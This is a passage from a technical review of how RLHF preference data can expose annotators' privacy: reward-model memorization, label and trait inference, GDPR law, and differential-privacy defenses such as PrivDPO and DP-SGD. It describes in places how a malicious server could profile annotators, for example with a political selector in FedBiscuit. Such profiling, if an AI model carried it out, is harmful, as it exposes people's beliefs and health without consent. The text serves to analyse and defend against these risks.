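Neither PREMIA nor the label-guessing test attacks a reward model directly. The weak PPO results describe the language model, so they would offer little reassurance to a company that also released the reward model. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models clearly separated the positive and negative examples they had trained on, while a reward model not trained on them gave both kinds similar scores. But every positive example contained an invented personal file path, so the reward models may have learned to reward such paths rather than memorized individual labels.

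The report on Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025) says that reward models tend to memorize heavily and that their performance collapses on a second pass through the same data. To keep the model accurate, the developers limited the first stage of training, on about 4 million examples, to one pass. This also avoided training the model to fit each label a second time.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization most directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model 25 times on different parts of the same data, with each comparison included in 20 runs and held out of the other five. A comparison's memorization score is the average probability the model gave to the correct label in the 20 runs, minus the average in the other five.

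For example, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on a comparison and 0.4 without it, the memorization score is 0.5. In this case, training on the comparison changes the model's guess from wrong to right. The researchers held out all of a person's comparisons together, so the score also includes what the model learned from that person's other choices.

The experiments used two public datasets: PRISM, with about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, and Community, with 137,000 from 770 people. For most comparisons, the model gave the correct label a high probability whether or not it had trained on them, so an attacker could usually guess these labels without relying on memorization. Few comparisons had high memorization scores.

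Some kinds of unusual judgment had high scores, but others did not. The reward models had learned to favor long answers and answers that comply with a request. When a person preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually got the label right only if they had trained on it. This fits the gradient formula, in which a choice that contradicts a model's confident prediction produces a larger update. In the PRISM data, the group with the highest memorization included comparisons in which the preferred answer was a single word.

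The models also memorized strong preferences more than weak ones. In PRISM, people score each response, and the training loss used the difference between the two scores, which could have made the models fit strong preferences more closely. But Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern in Community, where the loss didn't use preference strength.

In PRISM, the models were moderately accurate on comparisons about controversial political topics with or without training, possibly because opposing judgments partly cancel out in a shared model, as they seemed to in Kim and colleagues' experiment with 40 simulated clients. If so, some of the most sensitive judgments may be harder to recover from a finished model than a harmless preference for brevity.

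In Community, the models also relied more on memorization for people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or the topics it discussed, and concluded that the models had learned something specific to the group from its prompts and preferences.

These results are correlations, and five held-out runs give a noisy estimate for any one comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues studied memorization to improve reward models, so they didn't test whether an attacker could use it. An attacker would have only the released model, with no copy trained without the target's data. The attacker could use another reward model in place of that copy and look for comparisons that the two models rank differently. If most reward models score a long answer higher but the released one scores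 a one-word reply much higher, someone may have chosen that reply in the training data.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test. The auditor trains a reference model on separate data and uses it to guess each record's label. The attacker then receives either the true label or the guess, and tries to tell from the target model which one it is. The test doesn't require retraining the target model and can cover every record in its training data. The published experiments used advertising data and images, but the method should also work for a reward model. It would be especially informative about judgments the reference model gets wrong, because an attacker couldn't have guessed those labels from the text.

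## What recovered judgments can say about the annotator

A single label rarely reveals anything sensitive about an annotator. For example, an employer learns nothing useful about someone from their preference between two summaries of a post about a broken dishwasher. A long run of labels on abortion, religion, illness or sex can reveal more, because weak hints about the same trait add up. Jiang and colleagues argue that such choices could expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or employment discrimination. The risk depends on how closely preferences follow traits, and most measured links are weak.

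### How preferences differ between groups

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and the UK compare 28 chatbots two at a time. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so even a small difference in taste could move a model several places.

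*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the raters. PRISM is one of the two datasets in Verhoeven and colleagues' memorization study. In the model rankings, one model gained seven places among participants in Africa and another lost seven among those in Asia, although rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

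The prompts that participants wrote also varied with their personal traits. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did. Of the links the researchers tested between traits and topics, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. An attacker who reconstructs the prompts gets this information, which the labels alone don't provide.

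Other datasets record ratings instead of comparisons. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the US judge whether a chatbot was behaving safely in 350 conversations, and kept the ratings of 104. About 22% of the conversations dealt with race, 14% with politics and 7% with medicine. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzes these ratings together with those from earlier phases of the project. White women reported more safety problems than White men, while Asian women reported fewer than Asian men, so gender alone would be a poor predictor of how many problems a person reports.

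Gender and age have similarly modest effects on ratings of how polite an email is. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), women rated emails 0.04 points lower than men on average, and people over 25 rated them 0.08 to 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

Choices reveal more about an annotator when the responses express different values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with hand-picked responses. For example, the responses to one prompt might include a religious and a secular way of consoling someone after a loss. The researchers used each person's choices to place them on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both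 scales.

Ordinary chatbot responses usually don't offer such a choice. Between 60% and 80% of sets of four responses sampled in the usual way contained none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward security. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values produced traditional ones in 60% of sets, up from 15%. Zhang and colleagues recommend this technique because it helps developers learn what different people want. It also makes each label more informative about the annotator, and a malicious server could use it to profile annotators.

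### From group averages to one person

Inferring something about a person from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) examines it in models that predict annotators' labels. Suppose a pool of annotators is half older and half younger people, and 55% of the older people and 45% of the younger people prefer the more formal of two answers. A study with enough participants would easily detect this difference, but an attacker who guessed someone's age group from one such choice would be right only 55% of the time.

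The DICES ratings show how much individuals vary within groups. A statistical model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of the study raised this to 60.4%. Those added factors alone explained about 28%, but part of that probably comes from the phases, which used partly different conversations and raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise concludes that demographic traits have little influence on individual labels, and cites other work in which attitudes related to the task mattered more.

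In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large language model, one PRISM conversation at a time and asked it to guess the participant's traits, as an attacker would need to do. The table compares its F1 scores, which here are roughly the percentage of correct guesses, with the scores for always guessing the most common group.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
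|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

The model beat the simple guess on only two of the seven traits, even though it had the person's own words, which usually contain more clues than a choice between two answers. But the result covers a single conversation, and an attacker may have hundreds of choices.

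A long record can reveal far more. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (*Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, 2013) studied the Facebook pages that more than 58,000 volunteers had liked. Given the likes of one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Likes are easier to interpret than preference labels because people can like a politician's or a church's page directly.

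### What ten labels add up to

Suppose half of all annotators have some trait, and an attacker has recovered ten labels from one person. In each comparison, people with the trait choose one particular response 65% of the time, and people without it choose that response 35% of the time. Call a label that matches the first group's usual choice an agreeing label. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the trait = prior odds × (0.65 / 0.35)^(agreeing labels − other labels).

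The attacker starts at 50%, so the prior odds are 1. Each agreeing label multiplies the odds by about 1.86, and each disagreeing label divides them by the same amount. If seven of the ten labels agree and three disagree, the odds are 1.86⁴, or about 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

| Agreeing labels out of ten | Probability of the trait | Share of people with the trait who give this result |
|---|---|---|
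| 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 6 | 78% | 24% |
| 7 | 92% | 25% |
| 8 | 98% | 18% |
| 9 | 99.3% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1% |

The remaining 9% or so of people with the trait give four or fewer agreeing labels, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that they probably don't have it. An attacker who always went with the majority of the labels, and guessed at random when they split evenly, would be right about 83% of the time.

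The calculation assumes that the labels are independent given the trait, meaning that among people who share the trait, knowing one of a person's choices doesn't help predict another. Real choices often violate this assumption. Someone who likes short answers will choose them on every topic, and someone with a relative in the police may judge every question about policing in the same way.

Correlation of this kind makes the attacker overconfident. Suppose the ten labels come from five questions, each asked twice, and the person answers the same way both times. Eight agreeing labels then count as only four out of five, and the probability is 86%, not 98%. If all ten labels repeat one judgment, ten agreeing labels provide no more evidence than one, so the probability is 65% instead of 99.8%.

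Three other assumptions matter as much:

- **How common the trait is.** If only 5% of people have it, seven agreeing labels raise the probability to 39%, so the attacker would still be wrong more often than right. Many of the traits that people most need to hide are rare.
- **How reliable the labels are.** If the attacker misreads a random quarter of them, seven apparently agreeing labels give 77% instead of 92%. A label that the attacker merely guessed from the text adds nothing, because the guess would be the same for every annotator.
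- **How strong the link is.** The figure of 65% is invented, and the group differences above suggest that many real links are weaker. At 55%, an attacker would need 67 independent labels to be right about 79% of the time.

The median number of comparisons per annotator is 67 in the dataset released by Zhang and colleagues and 19 in PRISM. But most of those comparisons probably have no link to any given sensitive trait, and the rest are unlikely to be independent of one another.

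### Recognizing the same annotator again

An attacker may also want to link two sets of labels to the same person without inferring any trait. An attacker who matched an anonymous client to a named account elsewhere would learn everything that account reveals.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that annotators have recognizable habits. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer in writing. The researchers reduced the influence of the sentences being judged and trained a classifier to tell which of the four had written an annotation. It was right 57.3% of the time with one annotation and 96.4% with the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

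The classifier chose among only four people and could use their writing, so the result doesn't show that 50 preference labels would identify someone. A simpler test based on features such as the length of the explanations reached 50.2% from one annotation. The labels also differed between annotators, as one person chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction", but the classifier used labels and explanations together. The finding applies most directly to preference data with written reasons, which 44% of the comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' dataset include.

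Evidence from ratings suggests a weaker personal signal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to train one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned a set of numbers for each person. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned to try both without knowing which was which. They preferred both to a generic model, but the personalized model had only a slight advantage over the pooled one. The ratings may have contained little specific to each person, the method may have missed what was there, or people's tastes may have changed. The learned numbers are still a profile of each person's preferences, so whoever holds them can learn about those preferences without recovering the original ratings.

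### Traits that leak without any label

Wu and colleagues' FedBiscuit trains a separate selector for each cluster of like-minded clients. The losses that clients report give the server a preference profile as part of normal operation. The server collects these losses even from clients it hasn't picked for training, and it assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If a cluster gets too many clients, the server moves some of them to another that suits them less well.

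Suppose a client reports losses of 0.40, 0.75 and 1.10 for three selectors. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 67%, 47% and 33% for the choices the person made, so the first selector fits them best. The server can then use that selector to score its own pairs of responses, such as a religious and a secular message of condolence. If the religious one scores higher, the person may well prefer it too. The server can infer this without recovering any labels. Moving the client to another cluster doesn't hide anything, because the server already has the losses.

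The inference can still be wrong, because the selectors may differ mainly in the length of the answers they favor or the topics they handle well. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, clients had different mixes of 18 subject areas, so a cluster might reflect what people asked about more than what they liked. A malicious server could remove some of this doubt by training one selector on political comparisons and including it in the set. A client's loss on that selector would then measure political agreement, if the client had judged political questions. Secure aggregation can't hide the losses, because the server needs each client's losses to assign that client to a cluster.

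In some designs, each client represents people who share a trait. In the forerunner of APPA that Srewa and colleagues tested, that trait can be an age group, a region or a political leaning. Anyone who knows which client a person belongs to, and what it represents, knows the person's trait before training starts. The scores the client sends also show the group's average opinions, which may differ from the person's own.

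*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes the general point that combining pieces of information can cause harm even when no text leaks word for word. A defense that blocks only label recovery would therefore not prevent this kind of harm.

### When European law protects an inferred preference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments that a bank's shareholders and creditors had submitted to an EU agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that comments stripped of names may be personal data for one organization and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify who wrote them. By this reasoning, a preference label attached to a user account is personal data for the company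 that runs the account.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and several other traits. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court held that these rules also cover data from which someone could deduce such a trait. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to name their partners in declarations published online, and a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

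A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a preference label. But in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else, so an inference doesn't have to be certain. A set of labels on political prompts could therefore count as sensitive data, while labels on the style of summaries probably would not. In these rulings, the Court didn't specify how probable an inference must be, so it is unclear whether a weak statistical link is enough.

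None of these cases involved training updates. The closest guidance is a December 2024 opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract those data from it or obtain them by querying it is insignificant. Regulators must decide this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

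If the same test applies to updates, a gradient from one known comparison would almost certainly count as personal data, because the server can compute the label from it. FedBiscuit's losses probably would too, since the server ties them to a particular client and uses them to classify that client's preferences. A finished model trained on many people's choices is a harder case. The Swedish privacy authority took a cautious view of model weights in the hospital pilot on heart failure, so companies can't assume that data stop being personal once training has turned them into numbers.

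Wu and colleagues write that collecting users' choices on a central server without explicit consent may violate the GDPR. The regulation allows legal grounds other than consent for processing ordinary personal data. If the updates are also personal data, processing them requires a legal ground even when the raw data stays on the phone.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

The GDPR protects both groups, but they face different risks. Paid raters usually know their judgments are being recorded. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, replaced names with codes and paid £9 an hour. Raters in Zhang and colleagues' study earned $28 to $90 an hour. Raters can decline a study about politics, but those who depend on the income may not feel free to.

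Paid raters can also produce very long records. The 34 annotators of Reddit summaries in Kim and colleagues' experiment averaged about 4,250 comparisons each. But these labels may reveal little about personal taste, because they partly reflect a shared standard. Wu and colleagues note that the people who labeled the summaries met from time to time to agree on their judgments. PRISM participants had no such standard, because the dataset was meant to record how people differ.

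The extra information collected from raters may be more revealing than their labels. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that seemingly harmless survey answers predicted raters' demographics, especially race and gender, much better than chance. Recovered labels would be more dangerous if combined with such a profile, and the company or platform that hires the raters may also have their names and payment details.

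Ordinary users often judge answers to their own questions, so the topics reflect their lives. They may pick preferred answers for years without thinking of it as a record, and the service usually knows who they are. They are also poorly placed to judge the risk. In *Beyond PII* (2025), people who tried to predict which personal attributes a language model could infer from text did only slightly better than chance. A user who agrees to share "feedback" may not realize that it could contain evidence of their religion or health.

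## What differential privacy promises an annotator

An annotator can't easily judge what their choices might reveal, but a developer can limit it by adding randomness to training. Differential privacy is the usual standard for how much randomness is enough. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that measures the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. If a label has this protection, anything an attacker sees would have been almost as likely if the annotator had preferred the other response. The privacy budget, epsilon, determines how close the two probabilities must be.

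### From epsilon to an attacker's belief

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one protected item, such as one label. A randomized training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) is in S ).

The output is whatever the attacker can observe, such as an update or a finished model. Either dataset can be D, so neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other. Many methods meet a weaker condition, which adds a small number δ to the right side of the inequality. δ is roughly the probability that the protection fails, so developers choose a tiny value.

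Jiang and colleagues convert the definition into a limit on belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so

odds after seeing the output ≤ e^ε × odds before.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% |
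| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | 86% |

These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has, and even if the attacker knows every other label in the dataset. They restrict only how much the attacker's belief can change, so an attacker who is already 90% sure of a label from reading the two responses can stay 90% sure. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what a model learns about people in general. If a released model shows that most people like direct answers, an attacker may guess that a particular annotator does too, but the guess would have been about as good if that person had never taken part.

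Real attacks often fall well short of the limit that differential privacy sets. In the RAIFLE experiments, the attack did little better than guessing at an epsilon of 20, although the limit at that epsilon is e^20, or almost 500 million.

One simple method reaches the ceiling exactly. Randomized response began as a survey technique in 1965, and it protects a preference label as follows:

1. The annotator picks a response, which gives the true label.
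2. The device keeps the label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise flips it.
3. Training uses only the result.

At an epsilon of 1, the device keeps 73% of labels and flips 27%. A server that applies the sign test to the resulting gradient still recovers the randomized label with certainty. If the server started at even odds, it is right 73% of the time when it treats that label as the annotator's own.

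### One label, one comparison or one person

The guarantee covers only the item that differs between D and D′, so an epsilon means little until the developer says what that item is.

| Unit of protection | What differs between D and D′ | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-level | One label | The prompt, the responses and the fact that the person judged them |
| Record-level | One whole comparison | Patterns that run through several of a person's comparisons |
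| User-level | Everything one person contributed | What the model learns about people in general |

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) protects only labels, because the prompts and responses in its setting are already public. Users who write their own prompts, like the Parkinson's patient in the earlier example, need at least record-level privacy.

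Even papers that protect the same unit can differ in how they define the neighboring datasets D and D′. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that some researchers add or remove one record, while others replace one record with another. A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so an epsilon of 1 under the first convention guarantees only an epsilon of 2 under the second. Flipping a label is a replacement. Leaving δ aside, if a paper reports an epsilon of 1 under the first convention, an attacker who starts at even odds could be up to 88% sure of the label.

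Protecting each of a person's labels can still leave their opinion exposed. Suppose someone picks the secular response over the religious one in ten comparisons, and their phone randomizes each label at an epsilon of 1. An attacker who has the text of the comparisons can guess the person's opinion from the majority of the randomized labels, choosing at random if there is a tie. The guess is right about 93% of the time.

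Each label still has the promised protection. An attacker who already knew the other nine true labels could not learn more about the tenth than the limit allows. But the ten labels express one opinion, and their privacy budgets add up, so the person as a whole has an epsilon of 10. That allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000.

To give the whole person an epsilon of 1, the phone has to split that epsilon among the ten labels. Each label gets 0.1, so the phone leaves it unchanged with a probability of only 52.5%. The majority vote is now right about 56% of the time. If all ten randomized labels happen to agree, the attacker's confidence reaches 73%, the most an epsilon of 1 allows.

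Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this makes randomized response perform worse as each person contributes more. A formula from Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, helps to explain why. In their analysis, n randomized labels are worth about

n × ( (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) )²

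true ones. Suppose 1,800 people each give 50 labels and each person has an epsilon of 8. Each label gets 0.16, so the phone keeps it 54% of the time, and all 90,000 labels together are worth about 570 true ones. If each person gave a single label and spent the full 8 on it, the 1,800 labels would be worth almost 1,800. Asking people more questions would leave the developer with less information.

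Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose a method called AUP-RLHF, which avoids this by adding noise to gradients on a server that has the true labels. At each training step, the server

1. picks a random batch of people and averages each person's gradients over that person's own comparisons;
2. runs a noisy test of whether most of these averages lie close together, and stops training if they don't;
3. removes outliers;
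4. averages the rest, adds random noise and updates the model.

The average gradient over 50 comparisons varies less than a single gradient, so different people's averages should be closer together, and the server needs less noise to hide any one person's average. This explains why the error falls as people contribute more, instead of rising as it does under randomized response.

The experiments used Reddit summaries, with the data arranged as 1,800 users who each contributed 50 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. With an epsilon of 3 for each user, every private method won less than half the time. With an epsilon of 8, AUP-RLHF won 63% of the time on the Gemma-2-2B model, up from 39%. However, an epsilon of 8 gives a weak formal guarantee, because an attacker who starts at even odds could in principle become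 99.97% sure.

The method's advantage also depends on the privacy budget, epsilon. With 50 comparisons per user and an epsilon of 8, its noise was 0.189 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.750 for a simpler method that caps the length of each user's average gradient at a fixed value. With an epsilon of 1, the figures were 2.429 and 2.402, so the advantage disappeared.

### Noise on the client or at the server

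AUP-RLHF protects annotators from people who see the model, but not from the server, which has their true labels. Researchers call this the central model of differential privacy. In the local model, each client randomizes its data before sending anything. Wu, Thareja and colleagues study the local model because some people may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share their raw feedback.

Only the local model limits what an honest-but-curious server can learn from an individual update. A central guarantee also depends on the operator running the server as promised. If the server keeps a copy of the labels or adds too little noise, the annotators can't easily find out.

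The central model needs less noise, though. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan compare it with the local model for a reward model with a linear head and label-level privacy. In the local model, every label is noisy. In their central method, the server adds a single random term to the loss before minimizing it. The extra error due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons in the central model, but only to the square root of that number in the local one. Their privacy proof for the central method assumes that the server finds the exact minimum, which ordinary training only approaches. They suggest adding a little more noise to the final weights to cover the difference.

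Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each client needs to add only a small share of the noise, as long as the other participants are real.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Training on randomized labels as if they were true biases the model. Suppose the annotator preferred a, and let ψ be the probability that the model gives to b, the response they rejected. As before, v is the direction set by the text. The gradient for DPO is

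- −βψv, if the device keeps the label
- −β(ψ − 1)v, if the device flips it.

A reward model has the same gradients without the β. If the device flips the annotator's choice with probability q, the average multiplier on −βv is ψ − q instead of ψ. At an epsilon of 1, q is 0.27. If the model already gives the response the annotator chose a probability of 90%, then ψ is 0.1 and the average multiplier is −0.17, so training pushes the model away from that response on average. Even if every annotator agreed on this comparison, the model would settle at a probability of 73%.

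Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by changing the loss. Their corrected loss is

[ (1 − q) × loss for the label received − q × loss for the opposite label ] / (1 − 2q).

Subtracting the second term cancels the average effect of the flips, and dividing by 1 − 2q restores the original scale. The correction uses only the randomized label and q, so the server does not need the true label. If q were 0.5, the denominator would be zero and the labels would carry no information about the true preferences.

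The correction was designed for annotators' mistakes, whose rate a developer has to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that most real annotation errors correspond to flip rates of 5% to 20%. With randomized response, the device sets the flip rate, so the server has the exact value. Ordinary mistakes don't count toward the privacy guarantee, because nobody can be sure they occur at random with a known probability.

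Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had already derived a similar correction for reward models. Its gradient is the one above multiplied by 1 − 2q, which is 0.46 at an epsilon of 1. This factor is the same for every comparison, so a larger learning rate can compensate for it.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan also considered leaving the loss unchanged and building the flips into the model's predictions. If the model assigns probability s to response a, the predicted probability of the randomized label "a" is (1 − q)s + q(1 − s). Training then fits the scores to the randomized labels. Wu, Thareja and colleagues use this approach. The error bound that Chowdhury et al. derive for it applies only when epsilon exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the features and weights, while their bound for the corrected loss applies at any epsilon above zero.

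### DP-SGD

Randomized response protects only the label. To protect a whole comparison, developers generally use DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradient. Cho and Sun describe a training step roughly as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each comparison in the batch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a chosen maximum C, shorten it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
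3. Average the gradients.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry, in proportion to C.
5. Update the model with the result.

Clipping ensures that no comparison can move the total by more than C, whatever its text or label. The server can then add enough noise to hide a change of that size.

In the worked example of a linear head, the gradient was (−0.354, 0.354, −0.354) if the annotator preferred a, and (0.646, −0.646, 0.646) if they preferred b. Their lengths are 0.61 and 1.12. With the clipping threshold C set to 1, clipping leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to (0.577, −0.577, 0.577). Clipping therefore introduces its own bias by weakening the gradients of annotators whose preferences the model gave a low probability.

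Cho and Sun argue that this distortion is smaller for a reward model's head than for a chatbot. If no response's features are longer than L, the head's gradient can't be longer than 2L, so a developer can set C high enough that clipping rarely matters. DPO's gradient has no such limit. It contains the gradient of log π, where π is the probability the chatbot gives a response. This equals the gradient of π, divided by π, so it can be very large when π is very small.

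The server also has to add noise in every direction in which a comparison could move the gradient. Suppose the noise added to each entry of the summed gradient has a standard deviation of C. For the adapter with 12,288 parameters described earlier, the noise vector has a length of about 111C, while one comparison contributes at most C, so the batch must be large before the signal stands out from the noise.

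DP-SGD can hide private prompts as well as labels, but it usually relies on a trusted server. To get the same protection against the server, each client would have to clip its own gradients and add all the noise itself. Computing a separate gradient for each comparison is also slow. On Jiang and colleagues' hardware, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### PrivDPO and randomized response give the same update

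Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO for cases where only the label is private. Flipping the label moves the gradient only along the preference axis, so they add randomness in that direction alone. For each comparison, the program

1. computes ψ, the probability that the model gives to the rejected response;
2. draws a random number;
3. with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), multiplies the loss by 1 + (1/ψ) × 1/(e^ε − 1);
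4. otherwise, multiplies the loss by 1 − (1/ψ) × (1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)), which is always negative;
5. passes the rescaled loss to an ordinary optimizer.

A negative multiplier makes the optimizer increase the loss, which moves the model toward the response the annotator rejected. The program doesn't need to handle each gradient separately, so this takes hardly any longer than ordinary DPO.

The ordinary gradient is −βψv. Multiplying it by the two random weights cancels the 1/ψ and gives −βv times either

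- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1).

With these two values, a comparison produces the same two possible gradients whether it is labeled a or b, but with the probabilities exchanged. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, as the definition requires. Randomly reversing only the gradient's sign would not protect the label, because the gradient's length also depends on the label.

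Randomized response with the corrected loss produces exactly the same values. With a flip probability of q = 1/(e^ε + 1), q/(1 − 2q) equals 1/(e^ε − 1). If the device keeps the label, the corrected loss multiplies −βv by

[ (1 − q)ψ − q(ψ − 1) ] / (1 − 2q) = ψ + q/(1 − 2q) = ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1).

If the device flips the label, the multiplier is

[ (1 − q)(ψ − 1) − qψ ] / (1 − 2q) = ψ − 1 − q/(1 − 2q) = ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

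The probabilities match too, because the device keeps the label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The gradient Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published for their robust DPO loss gives the same result when q has this value. The table shows the multipliers for ε = 1 and a model that gives the preferred response a probability of 90%.

| Method | 73% of the time | 27% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
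| Ordinary DPO, no privacy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Randomized response, uncorrected | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| Randomized response, corrected loss | 0.68 | −1.48 | 0.10 |
| PrivDPO | 0.68 | −1.48 | 0.10 |

The bias of randomized response can be removed by processing the flipped labels, because the corrected loss uses only the flipped label and q. Jiang and colleagues write that this processing isn't enough and that the correction requires the special structure of DPO. Their experiments compare PrivDPO with the uncorrected version, so its advantage is evidence for correcting the bias, not for a better kind of randomness.

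Unlike randomized response, PrivDPO needs the true label during training, to compute ψ. With randomized response, a phone can randomize the label as soon as the annotator makes a choice and then delete the original. It can then send the randomized label to a server or train on it locally.

Neither method hides the text. Every gradient still lies along v, so an attack that reconstructs prompts from gradients works as before and may even become easier. Under ordinary DPO, a comparison that the model already predicts well has a gradient close to zero. At an epsilon of 1, the multiplier under either private method always exceeds 0.58 in absolute value, so the same comparison has a much larger gradient.

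The guarantee also assumes that the random choices stay secret. Jiang and colleagues fixed the random seed at zero in most of their experiments, which makes the results easy to reproduce. In a real system, an attacker who knew the seed could work out which labels the program had flipped. Private training also does not remove what a model has already learned, so if the starting model had trained on the same labels without protection, its weights could still reveal them.

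### Using a comparison more than once

Jiang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single pass through the data. If the program reuses a comparison with a new random choice, the attacker gets a second independent hint about the same label. By sequential composition, the budgets of the two uses add up. Two passes at an epsilon of 1 give an epsilon of 2, which raises the limit on an attacker's confidence from 73% to 88%. After ten passes, an attacker who saw each gradient separately could take a majority vote and be right about 93% of the time, the same as with ten labels that express one opinion.

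This matters for federated systems such as FedBis, where a client may use the same comparison many times over hundreds of rounds.

Randomized response can avoid this problem because the phone randomizes each label once and reuses the result in every pass. The attacker learns nothing more about the true label from additional passes, so epsilon stays at 1. A developer could do the same with PrivDPO by storing the random choice for each comparison, but the model would then train repeatedly on the same wrong labels and may memorize them.

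If a developer splits the comparisons into separate parts and uses each part once at an epsilon of 1, the epsilons don't add up, and each comparison still has an epsilon of 1. Cho and Sun call this parallel composition. The same epsilon holds for an annotator only if all of that person's comparisons are in the same part.

DP-SGD usually makes several passes over the data, and its total privacy budget depends on the noise, the batch size and the number of steps. Developers calculate it with methods that give a smaller total than simple addition. Jiang and colleagues say those methods don't directly apply to PrivDPO, so they add up its budgets instead.

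### Models that learn from a private reward model

If training uses a differentially private output without going back to the protected data, the result keeps the output's guarantee. This property, called post-processing, means a developer may need to privatize only the reward model.

Cho and Sun first train a reward model with DP-SGD. When a user later asks a question, an existing chatbot writes several responses, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The annotators' comparisons can affect the answer only through the reward model, so answering any number of questions uses no more of the privacy budget. Training a chatbot with PPO on the private reward model's scores would not use any more of it either.

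Some other methods add noise both when training the reward model and when training the chatbot. If both stages use the same comparisons, the developer has to divide either the data or the privacy budget between them. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer has to add the noise when training the chatbot.

If FedBis clients trained the selector privately, post-processing would also extend the same guarantee to the chatbot that the server trains using the selector.

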